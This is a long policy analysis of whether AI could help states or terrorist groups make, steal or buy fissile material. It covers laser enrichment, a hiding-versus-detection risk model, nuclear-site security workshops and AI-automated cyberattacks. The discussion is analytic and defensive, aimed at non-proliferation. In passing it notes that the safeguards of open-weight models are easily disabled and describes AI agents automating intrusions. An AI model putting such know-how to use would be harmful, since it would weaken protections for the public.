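3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. Files are much easier to smuggle than machine parts, so a state with the right printers might make components that export controls would stop it from buying. Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes US officials' concern about this. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, speculated that 3D printing might let states move towards a bomb faster and more secretly.

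A manufacturer needs more than the file, however. According to Montgomery, large components are difficult to print, much of the work before and after printing is still manual, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave than about machined ones. Experts at a workshop held by the Stanley Center (2019), an American peace and security foundation, concluded that the technology would change which tacit knowledge manufacturing requires but would not eliminate the need for it. A factory would need fewer traditional machinists and more people skilled in computer-aided design, metal powders and the printers.

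Printing could also create new clues. Some of the powders are already under export control, and an order for an unusual one may alert the authorities, as orders for certain metal tubes did in the past. Printing the machines would not make a finished plant harder to detect either. Montgomery points out that a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and heat probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean plant at Kangson. He found no evidence that 3D printing had yet increased the risk of states or groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

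AI could make 3D printing more useful by helping less experienced people design parts and find defects. This might fill an important gap for a state that already has most of the industrial base it needs, but it would replace only one of the many workshops a terrorist group would need.

### Laser enrichment

Enrichment technology is changing even without AI. On 1 December 2026, World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the American regulator had approved a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. Its owner, Global Laser Enrichment, plans to separate uranium isotopes with lasers instead of centrifuges. The plant would recover usable uranium from the government's depleted uranium and make reactor fuel enriched to no more than 8%. The licence allows up to 6 million separative work units a year, about 1,200 times what one bomb requires.

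GLE has begun preparing the site and is still scaling up the technology, but it has not made a final decision to invest. It aims to start commercial operation by 2030, according to NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*. Earlier plans failed. According to Acton's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, an American company abandoned the country's own laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 the same company decided that the method GLE now uses was too expensive. GLE got a licence for a plant in North Carolina in 2012 but never built the plant, and the NRC lists the licence as terminated in January 2021.

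These were partly commercial failures, and a process too expensive for power companies might still suit a government that wanted one bomb's worth of HEU a year. The history is better evidence that laser enrichment is difficult than that it would be useless for weapons. The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* quotes an expert who saw GLE's unpublished assessment of the risk. According to that assessment, the greatest barrier to the technology's spread was its "significantly greater technological difficulty" compared with centrifuges. GLE had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the decades of slow development support it.

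Analysts worry mainly about concealment. NTI cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant smaller than a basketball court could make about 30 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. Such a plant could fit in a warehouse and might use little electricity, so it would be harder to find with satellite images. *SILEX*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that inspectors have learned to recognise centrifuge plants, whereas a laser plant could look like any other industrial building. Lasers and precision optics also have many civilian uses, so buying them would arouse less suspicion than buying centrifuge parts.

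The saving in space is smaller than it sounds, because NTI compares the small laser plant with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. A government could already hide Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant in a modest building. Lasers would mainly add purchases and clues that inspectors do not yet know how to spot.

AI might speed the spread of laser enrichment more than its critics have allowed for. If the main barrier is technical difficulty, better technical help weakens it. Snyder, who wrote a proliferation assessment of the technology, told Space Daily that a commercial success should lead other countries to follow, as they did with earlier enrichment methods. They would then know the method was worth the effort, and AI could help them solve the engineering problems without access to GLE's secrets.

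Terrorist groups are still far from being able to use this technology. CSIS calls the barriers for groups without a state "prohibitive", and NTI thinks that many states would also struggle to get the high-powered lasers. Some governments may not need secrecy or AI to enrich uranium. *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) criticises the Trump administration for apparently tolerating the spread of enrichment to some countries while using force to prevent it in Iran.

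### AI for finding hidden plants

AI can also help the people looking for secret plants. Allison and Herzog describe commercial satellites that photograph the ground every day, thermal sensors that can detect heat from a reactor or an enrichment plant, and software that searches the images for anything unusual. National intelligence agencies run similar software on trade, shipping and financial records to look for illicit purchases. The IAEA is using AI to improve remote monitoring and inspections.

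Early results have been mixed. Montgomery cites an American laboratory that used machine learning to look for weapons-related activity in news articles and missed known cases. He also warns that a government could use AI to fake images and spread false reports to hide such activity. Published satellite images also show that government which kinds of building analysts can identify, and so what it needs to disguise.

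False alarms are another difficulty, because there are far more ordinary warehouses than hidden plants. If software screened 100,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 innocent sites. Combining images with records of purchases and power use would shorten the list, but a small plant gives off fewer signals.

Inspectors also adopt new tools slowly. Allison and Herzog note that promising software can go unused for years while agencies test its reliability or deal with objections about sovereignty and commercial secrecy. But someone planning a secret plant can use a better AI model the day it comes out.

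Satellites are less likely to expose a terrorist group than a state, since the group would probably work in a small building that nobody has reason to photograph. Its purchases are more likely to give it away, because it has to persuade strangers to sell it unusual equipment and cannot disguise the orders as part of a civil nuclear industry, as a state can. Software that connects orders from several front companies could therefore help police detect terrorist groups even if it did little to expose state programs.

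### Allison and Herzog's model of the race

Allison and Herzog set out the contest between hiding and finding as a mathematical model. P stands for a state's ability to pursue a weapon without anyone noticing, with the help of AI, 3D printing and similar tools. D stands for the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to find it. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

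RAI = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30 in 2025, reflecting the common view that detection is well ahead. The units are arbitrary, so only changes in the gap matter.

P rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears a ceiling of 120. The ceiling represents physical limits, such as how much material a plant can process, which remain even if design becomes very easy. The three scenarios differ in how fast P grows in its early years:

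- In "Limited AI", P doubles about every 36 months, and AI levels off at roughly the ability of a capable graduate student.
- In "Disruptive AI", it doubles every 25 months.
- In "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months.

D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. With ordinary investment, it rises 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. In a "moonshot" programme, it rises 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6.

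The index determines the chance that someone discovers a secret programme. With ordinary investment, the equation is:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detecting a secret attempt is 98% if detection leads by 10 points and 12% if hiding leads by 10 points, and it never falls below 10%. In the model, states begin a secret attempt once every 20 years on average, based on about ten capable states with a 0.5% chance each a year. Some versions add opportunism, meaning that this rate rises up to fourfold once hiding is far enough ahead for governments to feel safe.

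The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot detection, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early spending on detection nearly eliminates the risk if AI advances slowly, but reduces it much less if AI advances very fast. For the fastest scenario, Allison and Herzog therefore put more weight on export controls, limits on access to AI models, and reducing governments' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also propose an international effort to develop detection tools with technology companies.

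Most of these results depend on when P overtakes D. Soon afterwards, the chance of detection falls close to its 10% minimum, so about 90% of attempts escape notice. At 0.05 attempts a year, this gives 0.045 undetected attempts for each year that P is ahead of D. With ordinary detection, P overtakes D after about 6.3 years in the limited scenario, 4.4 in the disruptive one and 1.1 in the transformative one. Multiplying the years left in the decade by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 undetected attempts, almost exactly the paper's 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40.

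By the same arithmetic, the moonshot delays the crossing by only about four months in the transformative scenario. In the limited scenario the delay is four years, which moves the crossing to about year 10.3, just after the period the table covers. The risk in that row is therefore near zero partly because the table stops at ten years. Governments would have to keep improving detection to preserve the benefit.

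Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, meant to organise thinking about the race, not to predict its outcome. They acknowledge that the model leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, on which real decisions to build a bomb depend. In their tests, the results are most sensitive to how strongly governments respond to an opportunity and to the minimum chance of detection. They write that raising this minimum from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their equation gives a reduction of about 6%.

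The starting values are also open to dispute. A starting value of −30 makes detection almost certain, which is hard to reconcile with Kemp's conclusion about secret centrifuge programmes. If he is right, hiding a programme has been easier than detecting one for years, and detection has less of an advantage for AI to overturn. He concludes that policy should focus on states' motives, which is close to what Allison and Herzog recommend for the transformative scenario.

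AI models are already more capable than the limited scenario assumes they will ever become. That does not mean P is following one of the faster curves, because P also depends on machines, materials and how well a government uses them. An AI system can become twice as good at science in a few months without a similar improvement in a country's factories.

The model covers only states, and lowering the starting value of P would not make it fit a terrorist group, because it counts attempts that go undetected whether or not they produce any material. For a state with experienced engineers, discovery may be the main danger to a secret programme. A terrorist group would be more likely to fail even if nobody intervened.

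### If AI found a much easier route

Better advice and cheaper parts would make existing methods easier. AI research might also produce a new way to make a nuclear bomb, perhaps by accident. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes how this could happen in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage to power his house. The design works, and he shares it online. He never asks whether it could be turned into a bomb, so he gets no warning that it easily could. Other people eventually work this out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

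In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth says the root problem is that the user fails to ask the right question. Nobody in the story wants to do harm, so a safeguard that looks for suspicious users would find none. People also have an excellent reason to spread the design, unlike in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where the discovery itself is a recipe for a weapon.

Existing thermonuclear weapons use a fission bomb to start the fusion reaction, so they require HEU or plutonium. Allison and Herzog mention that AI might help established nuclear states develop a pure-fusion weapon, which would need no fissile material. If such a weapon were also cheap and simple, guarding uranium and plutonium would not protect against it.

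A human inventor could make the same mistake, but AI could make it more common by producing inventions faster than people can examine them, for users who do not understand the inventions. An assistant that warned users of serious dangers without being asked would help, provided that it recognised the dangers and that every widely available model did the same.

Laser enrichment is a mild real example of the same pattern. Companies are developing it to make cheaper fuel, but it could also make weapons material easier to produce. Analysts warned about this danger years before the Paducah plant got its licence, and the American government still judged the plant worth having, which shows that a profitable technology can still go ahead after people recognise its dangerous use.

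The chance that AI will make fissile material much easier to produce depends partly on how far its success in science carries over to industry. Allison and Herzog cite research in which large models produced new proofs, chemical reaction mechanisms and algorithms, and models have improved greatly since. Unlike a proof, which is complete once someone has written and checked it, an enrichment method has to be turned into a plant, with equipment that runs for months and staff who can repair it. Researchers have understood the basic physics of laser enrichment for decades, yet GLE finished its large-scale demonstration only in 2025 and still has no commercial plant.

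AI could shorten that interval by running simulations and suggesting which experiments to try. A new process might also be so simple that the interval would hardly matter. Nothing in physics requires enrichment to stay as laborious as it is now, so past difficulty does not rule this out.

Even a perfect enrichment process would still need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to produce a significant quantity of HEU, because natural uranium contains so little uranium-235. For a group to make its own material, a discovery would have to simplify nearly every step, from obtaining that uranium to producing the metal. A breakthrough in only one step would help states first, and each new state with HEU would give thieves another place to steal it.

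## Whether AI could help someone steal or buy material

A group that cannot make its own fissile material has to steal it or buy it. AI might help a thief choose a target and plan the theft, or help a smuggler find a buyer, but it cannot physically remove the material from storage.

### What the Vienna workshops found

The people who protect nuclear sites and the people who build AI models have had little contact. In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, brought them together in online meetings in July and October. The two organisations also consulted other experts separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) set out the Vienna Center's conclusions that December. The Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier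 AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) the following month.

The participants considered how criminals or terrorists might misuse general-purpose AI models, including agents that carry out tasks on their own. They concentrated on the theft of Category I material and on sabotage that releases enough radiation to harm the public. They left out radioactive sources in hospitals and weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear plants use. They also avoided weapon design, because access to material is the main obstacle and they could discuss site security without classified information about bombs.

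Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying out the plan. The experts generally agreed that AI would help most before the attack. The civil nuclear industry publishes more technical information than most attackers could understand without help, and a model could gather it, combine it and draw conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum describes AI as a possible "accelerant", meaning it would speed up known threats more than create new ones. The experts thought an attacker would probably still need physical access at the highest-risk sites.

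Some participants doubted that the newest models added much, since earlier software could already sift large amounts of data. Neither report describes an experiment that could settle the question, such as comparing plans people made with and without AI. The findings are the judgement of well-informed people early in the research, and the Forum calls its own account preliminary.

The Forum also paid for the workshops, although Lackner and Kara present the conclusions as their own. One conclusion, that the work of reducing the risk will fall disproportionately on the nuclear side, suits AI companies. But the main reason for it is sound regardless of who paid. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a malicious user can easily disable their safeguards.

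### How much a better plan would help

Insiders committed nearly all the known thefts of HEU and plutonium, and an insider already knows where the material is and how colleagues guard it. Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium from the institute where he worked, would have gained little from an AI model that could analyse public documents. Help with choosing a target is more useful to outsiders.

If AI doubled outsiders' chance of a successful theft in Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism, the risk of an attack within a decade would rise from 29% to about 34%. Both workshop reports also raise the possibility that AI could help outsiders deceive or recruit staff. If AI also doubled the success rate of insider thefts, the risk would reach about 43%.

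Those figures treat AI as a general improvement in a thief's abilities. Its effect could be larger if it helped groups find the worst-protected sites. Suppose 100 sites hold enough material for a bomb, and a raid would have a 1% chance of success at 95 of them and a 20% chance at the other five. A group that picked a site at random would have about a 2% chance of success, while one that could identify the weak sites would have a 20% chance, even without better weapons or training. If governments brought the five weak sites up to the standard of the rest, the group's chance would fall to 1% however good its AI was.

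It is uncertain whether a model could identify the weak sites from public information. The public sources behind the NTI Index do not show whether the guards at a particular building are careless. A model could read far more than NTI's researchers do, and the experts feared that it might also infer details that the publishers had deliberately withheld. But some of its inferences would be wrong, and a group might not find out which ones until the raid.

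The workshops dealt with civil sites, but most HEU is military, and military programmes publish much less about where and how they store it. The finding about public information therefore applies more to civil plutonium than to HEU.

### What AI-assisted cyberattacks suggest

The closest thing to a measurement of how much AI helps with gathering information comes from another industry. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Claroty used AI to recreate six months of manual research on a brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. If the original work filled a 40-hour week, the AI was more than 2,000 times as fast. Claroty already had the results, so it could recognise a good answer, and commercial refrigerators are easier to study than a guarded store. Even so, a saving this large casts doubt on the view that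 newer models add little.

Models can now also carry out much of a cyberattack. The FBI's public notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), warns that attackers are using AI agents to automate several stages of an intrusion, from exploring a network to copying its data. The campaigns began in October or earlier and have reached several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the American cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

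Some attackers are interested in industrial equipment as well as data. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American agencies described an "active threat" from AI-generated scripts aimed at the controllers that run pumps and other machinery. The experts' view that AI would help mainly before an attack therefore already looks outdated for cyberattacks, though it still seems right for physical theft.

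The evidence is less clear on who is using AI and with what effect. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence firm, found signs that an Iranian government-backed group was building AI models into its operations. Sabin reports that the firm suspects the group or an affiliate carried out two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems, but has not determined whether AI played a role in them. A Claroty executive thinks political conflict is driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI is.

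Much of the public evidence about nuclear sites consists of warnings rather than incidents. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* lists a malicious attack on a civil nuclear site among the country's most serious risks. *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) quotes the register's warning that AI can automate cyberattacks and "lower the barrier for entry". EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, pointed out that the register's scenario is disruption to normal operations while investigators check that critical systems are unaffected.

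Such an attack could be expensive and alarming, but it would not bring anyone closer to a bomb. A cyberattack would help thieves if it weakened the defences around weapons-usable material or exposed secret information about them. The workshop participants thought hackers might support a physical attack in this way. The thieves would still have to get past the remaining barriers and guards and escape with the material, so a site needs layers of security that do not all depend on the same computers.

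Many governments are poorly prepared for even the cyber part of such an attack. NTI found in September 2026 that cybersecurity requirements in most countries were outdated, incomplete or untested against current threats. In a paper published by the British nuclear regulator, the industrial security firm Dragos expects attackers to use new technology to strengthen their existing methods, develop new capabilities faster and make disruption easier for less skilled people. This broadly matches the workshops' view of AI as an accelerant.

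Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram now uses AI in combat and daily operations, but this is not evidence that the group is interested in nuclear sites.

AI companies may be among the first to notice someone's interest in stealing or buying fissile material. NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) discusses a report in which Anthropic described real attempts to misuse its models, including several in biology, and said it had disrupted each one. But a company can watch for misuse only on its own service, so a developer couldn't check the conversations of a group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

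### Whether AI could connect sellers and buyers

The workshops covered theft and sabotage but not the black market, so AI's effect on buying has to be inferred from known cases. In those cases, sellers with genuine HEU struggled to find buyers, while al-Qaeda had money but apparently met only swindlers. AI could help both sides search and translate, and might help some buyers and sellers find each other who otherwise never would have.

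AI could increase the danger even if nobody stole any more material, by helping thieves find capable buyers for what they have.

Even after a buyer and seller find each other, the buyer has to know that the material is genuine, and each side has to trust that the other is not working for the police. AI makes both harder by making it easier to lie convincingly. A swindler who once needed some technical knowledge and a good command of the buyer's language could use a model instead.

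AI could also make buyers less gullible. The people who were ready to pay $200,000 a kilogram for uranium in Georgia could have learned from a model that the price made no sense. But a model cannot identify what is in a container from a seller's description. Somebody has to test the material, which usually means meeting a stranger.

The effect of additional false offers depends on who makes them. In a hypothetical market with 100 offers of HEU, two are genuine, five come from undercover police and 93 come from swindlers. A buyer who follows them up in random order has a two-in-seven chance, or about 29%, of reaching a genuine seller before meeting the police. More swindlers would waste the buyer's time and money but leave that chance unchanged. If the police used AI to make 50 false offers instead of five, the chance would fall to two in 52, or about 4%.

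Swindlers would also make it harder for terrorists to buy real material, because fake sales use up a buyer's money and patience. It is safer for police to pose as sellers than as buyers, because a false request to buy might tempt someone with access to HEU to steal it.

In Bunn's model, doubling the chance that a black-market purchase succeeds raises the risk of an attack within a decade from 29% to 36%, and halving it lowers the risk to 25%. Between strangers, AI seems more likely to lower that chance by increasing fraud, because it can generate any number of false offers but cannot produce HEU. People who already trust each other and deal privately would be less exposed to fraud and would have less need of AI to find one another. AI may therefore have the least effect on the most dangerous sales.

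### AI on the guards' side

Operators rarely noticed the known thefts before the police seized the material, so facilities need better monitoring. Software could continuously compare access records, camera footage and material measurements, and might detect a slow series of small thefts like Smirnov's. But theft is so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, and guards who have investigated hundreds of false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

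AI might also improve material accounting by comparing instruments to find any that always err in the same direction. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error of this kind adds up to 80 kg. If the plant measures 100 equal batches and the 1% errors are instead random and independent, most cancel out, and the typical total is only about 8 kg. Finding the faulty instrument could therefore reduce the uncertainty from about 80 kg to 8 kg. That is still enough for a bomb, so the plant would need its guards and exit detectors as much as before.

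The nuclear industry is still working out how far to trust AI monitoring tools. The National Academies webinar *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* covers the use of AI to monitor nuclear materials and facilities and the risks of relying on it for security. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international project in which experts worked through a trial case of AI monitoring a power plant in real time.

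Nuclear plants are already adopting AI for other work. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of America's 94 power reactors have had the chance to use AI in their operations, and most have done so. The Vienna workshops deliberately left out attacks on AI inside nuclear facilities. If sites with HEU or plutonium come to depend on AI, their operators will have to protect it and be able to manage without it.

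Another defence is to publish less. The Frontier Model Forum points out that openness about nuclear sites posed less risk when people had to request documents and read them themselves. Lackner and Kara suggest that governments may need to reconsider the balance between transparency and security.

Secrecy is more likely to work for site security than for bomb physics, which nobody can change. When an operator changes how it protects a building, details that are already public go out of date. But secrecy also hides poor security from the journalists, local residents and researchers who might complain about it. Governments could reasonably withhold details of how a site protects its material while still publishing the rules the site must follow and whether anyone has tested the site's security.

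AI developers could instead try to keep the information out of their models. The Forum mentions removing it from the training data and using classifiers, which AI companies already apply to conversations about nuclear topics, but says it is still unclear how well filtering works. Even effective filtering would do little if an agent could look up the same documents online.

### Testing sites or testing models

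AI developers usually assess a dangerous ability by testing the model. In biology, for example, they can test whether a model knows things that would help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this approach works poorly for nuclear theft. Much of what would help a thief is ordinary knowledge about security and infrastructure, which becomes dangerous only when combined with details of a particular site. Those details are often secret, so a private company cannot write a realistic test or decide what score would be cause for concern. The Forum suggests that it may make more sense to focus on testing and strengthening the facilities.

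This argument is good, even though the industry making it has an interest in sharing the responsibility. A security team that used AI to look for weaknesses at its own site could fix what it found, and the fixes would protect against attackers using any AI model, including one without safeguards, and against attackers using no AI.

But each facility has to be tested separately, whereas a safeguard in a popular model works in every country at once. The governments with the worst security may also be the least willing to test. Results go out of date as models improve, which is why Lackner and Kara warn against treating nuclear security as a fixed checklist. They recommend regular, informal meetings where nuclear specialists could learn what current models can do and developers could learn which kinds of help would be most dangerous.

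A direct test of AI's effect would combine the two approaches. Two similar teams, one with a current AI model and one without, could each plan a theft from a mock facility, and experienced security staff could judge the plans. The organisers would have to keep the details secret but could publish the size of the difference between the teams. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show whether the doubters at the Vienna workshops were right.

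Regulators need enough staff to test security against attackers who use AI and to make operators act on the results. In October, Congress's auditors found that staff cuts had already reduced oversight of nuclear material security in the United States (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). Governments could use the IAEA's coming revision of its security guidance to recommend such tests.
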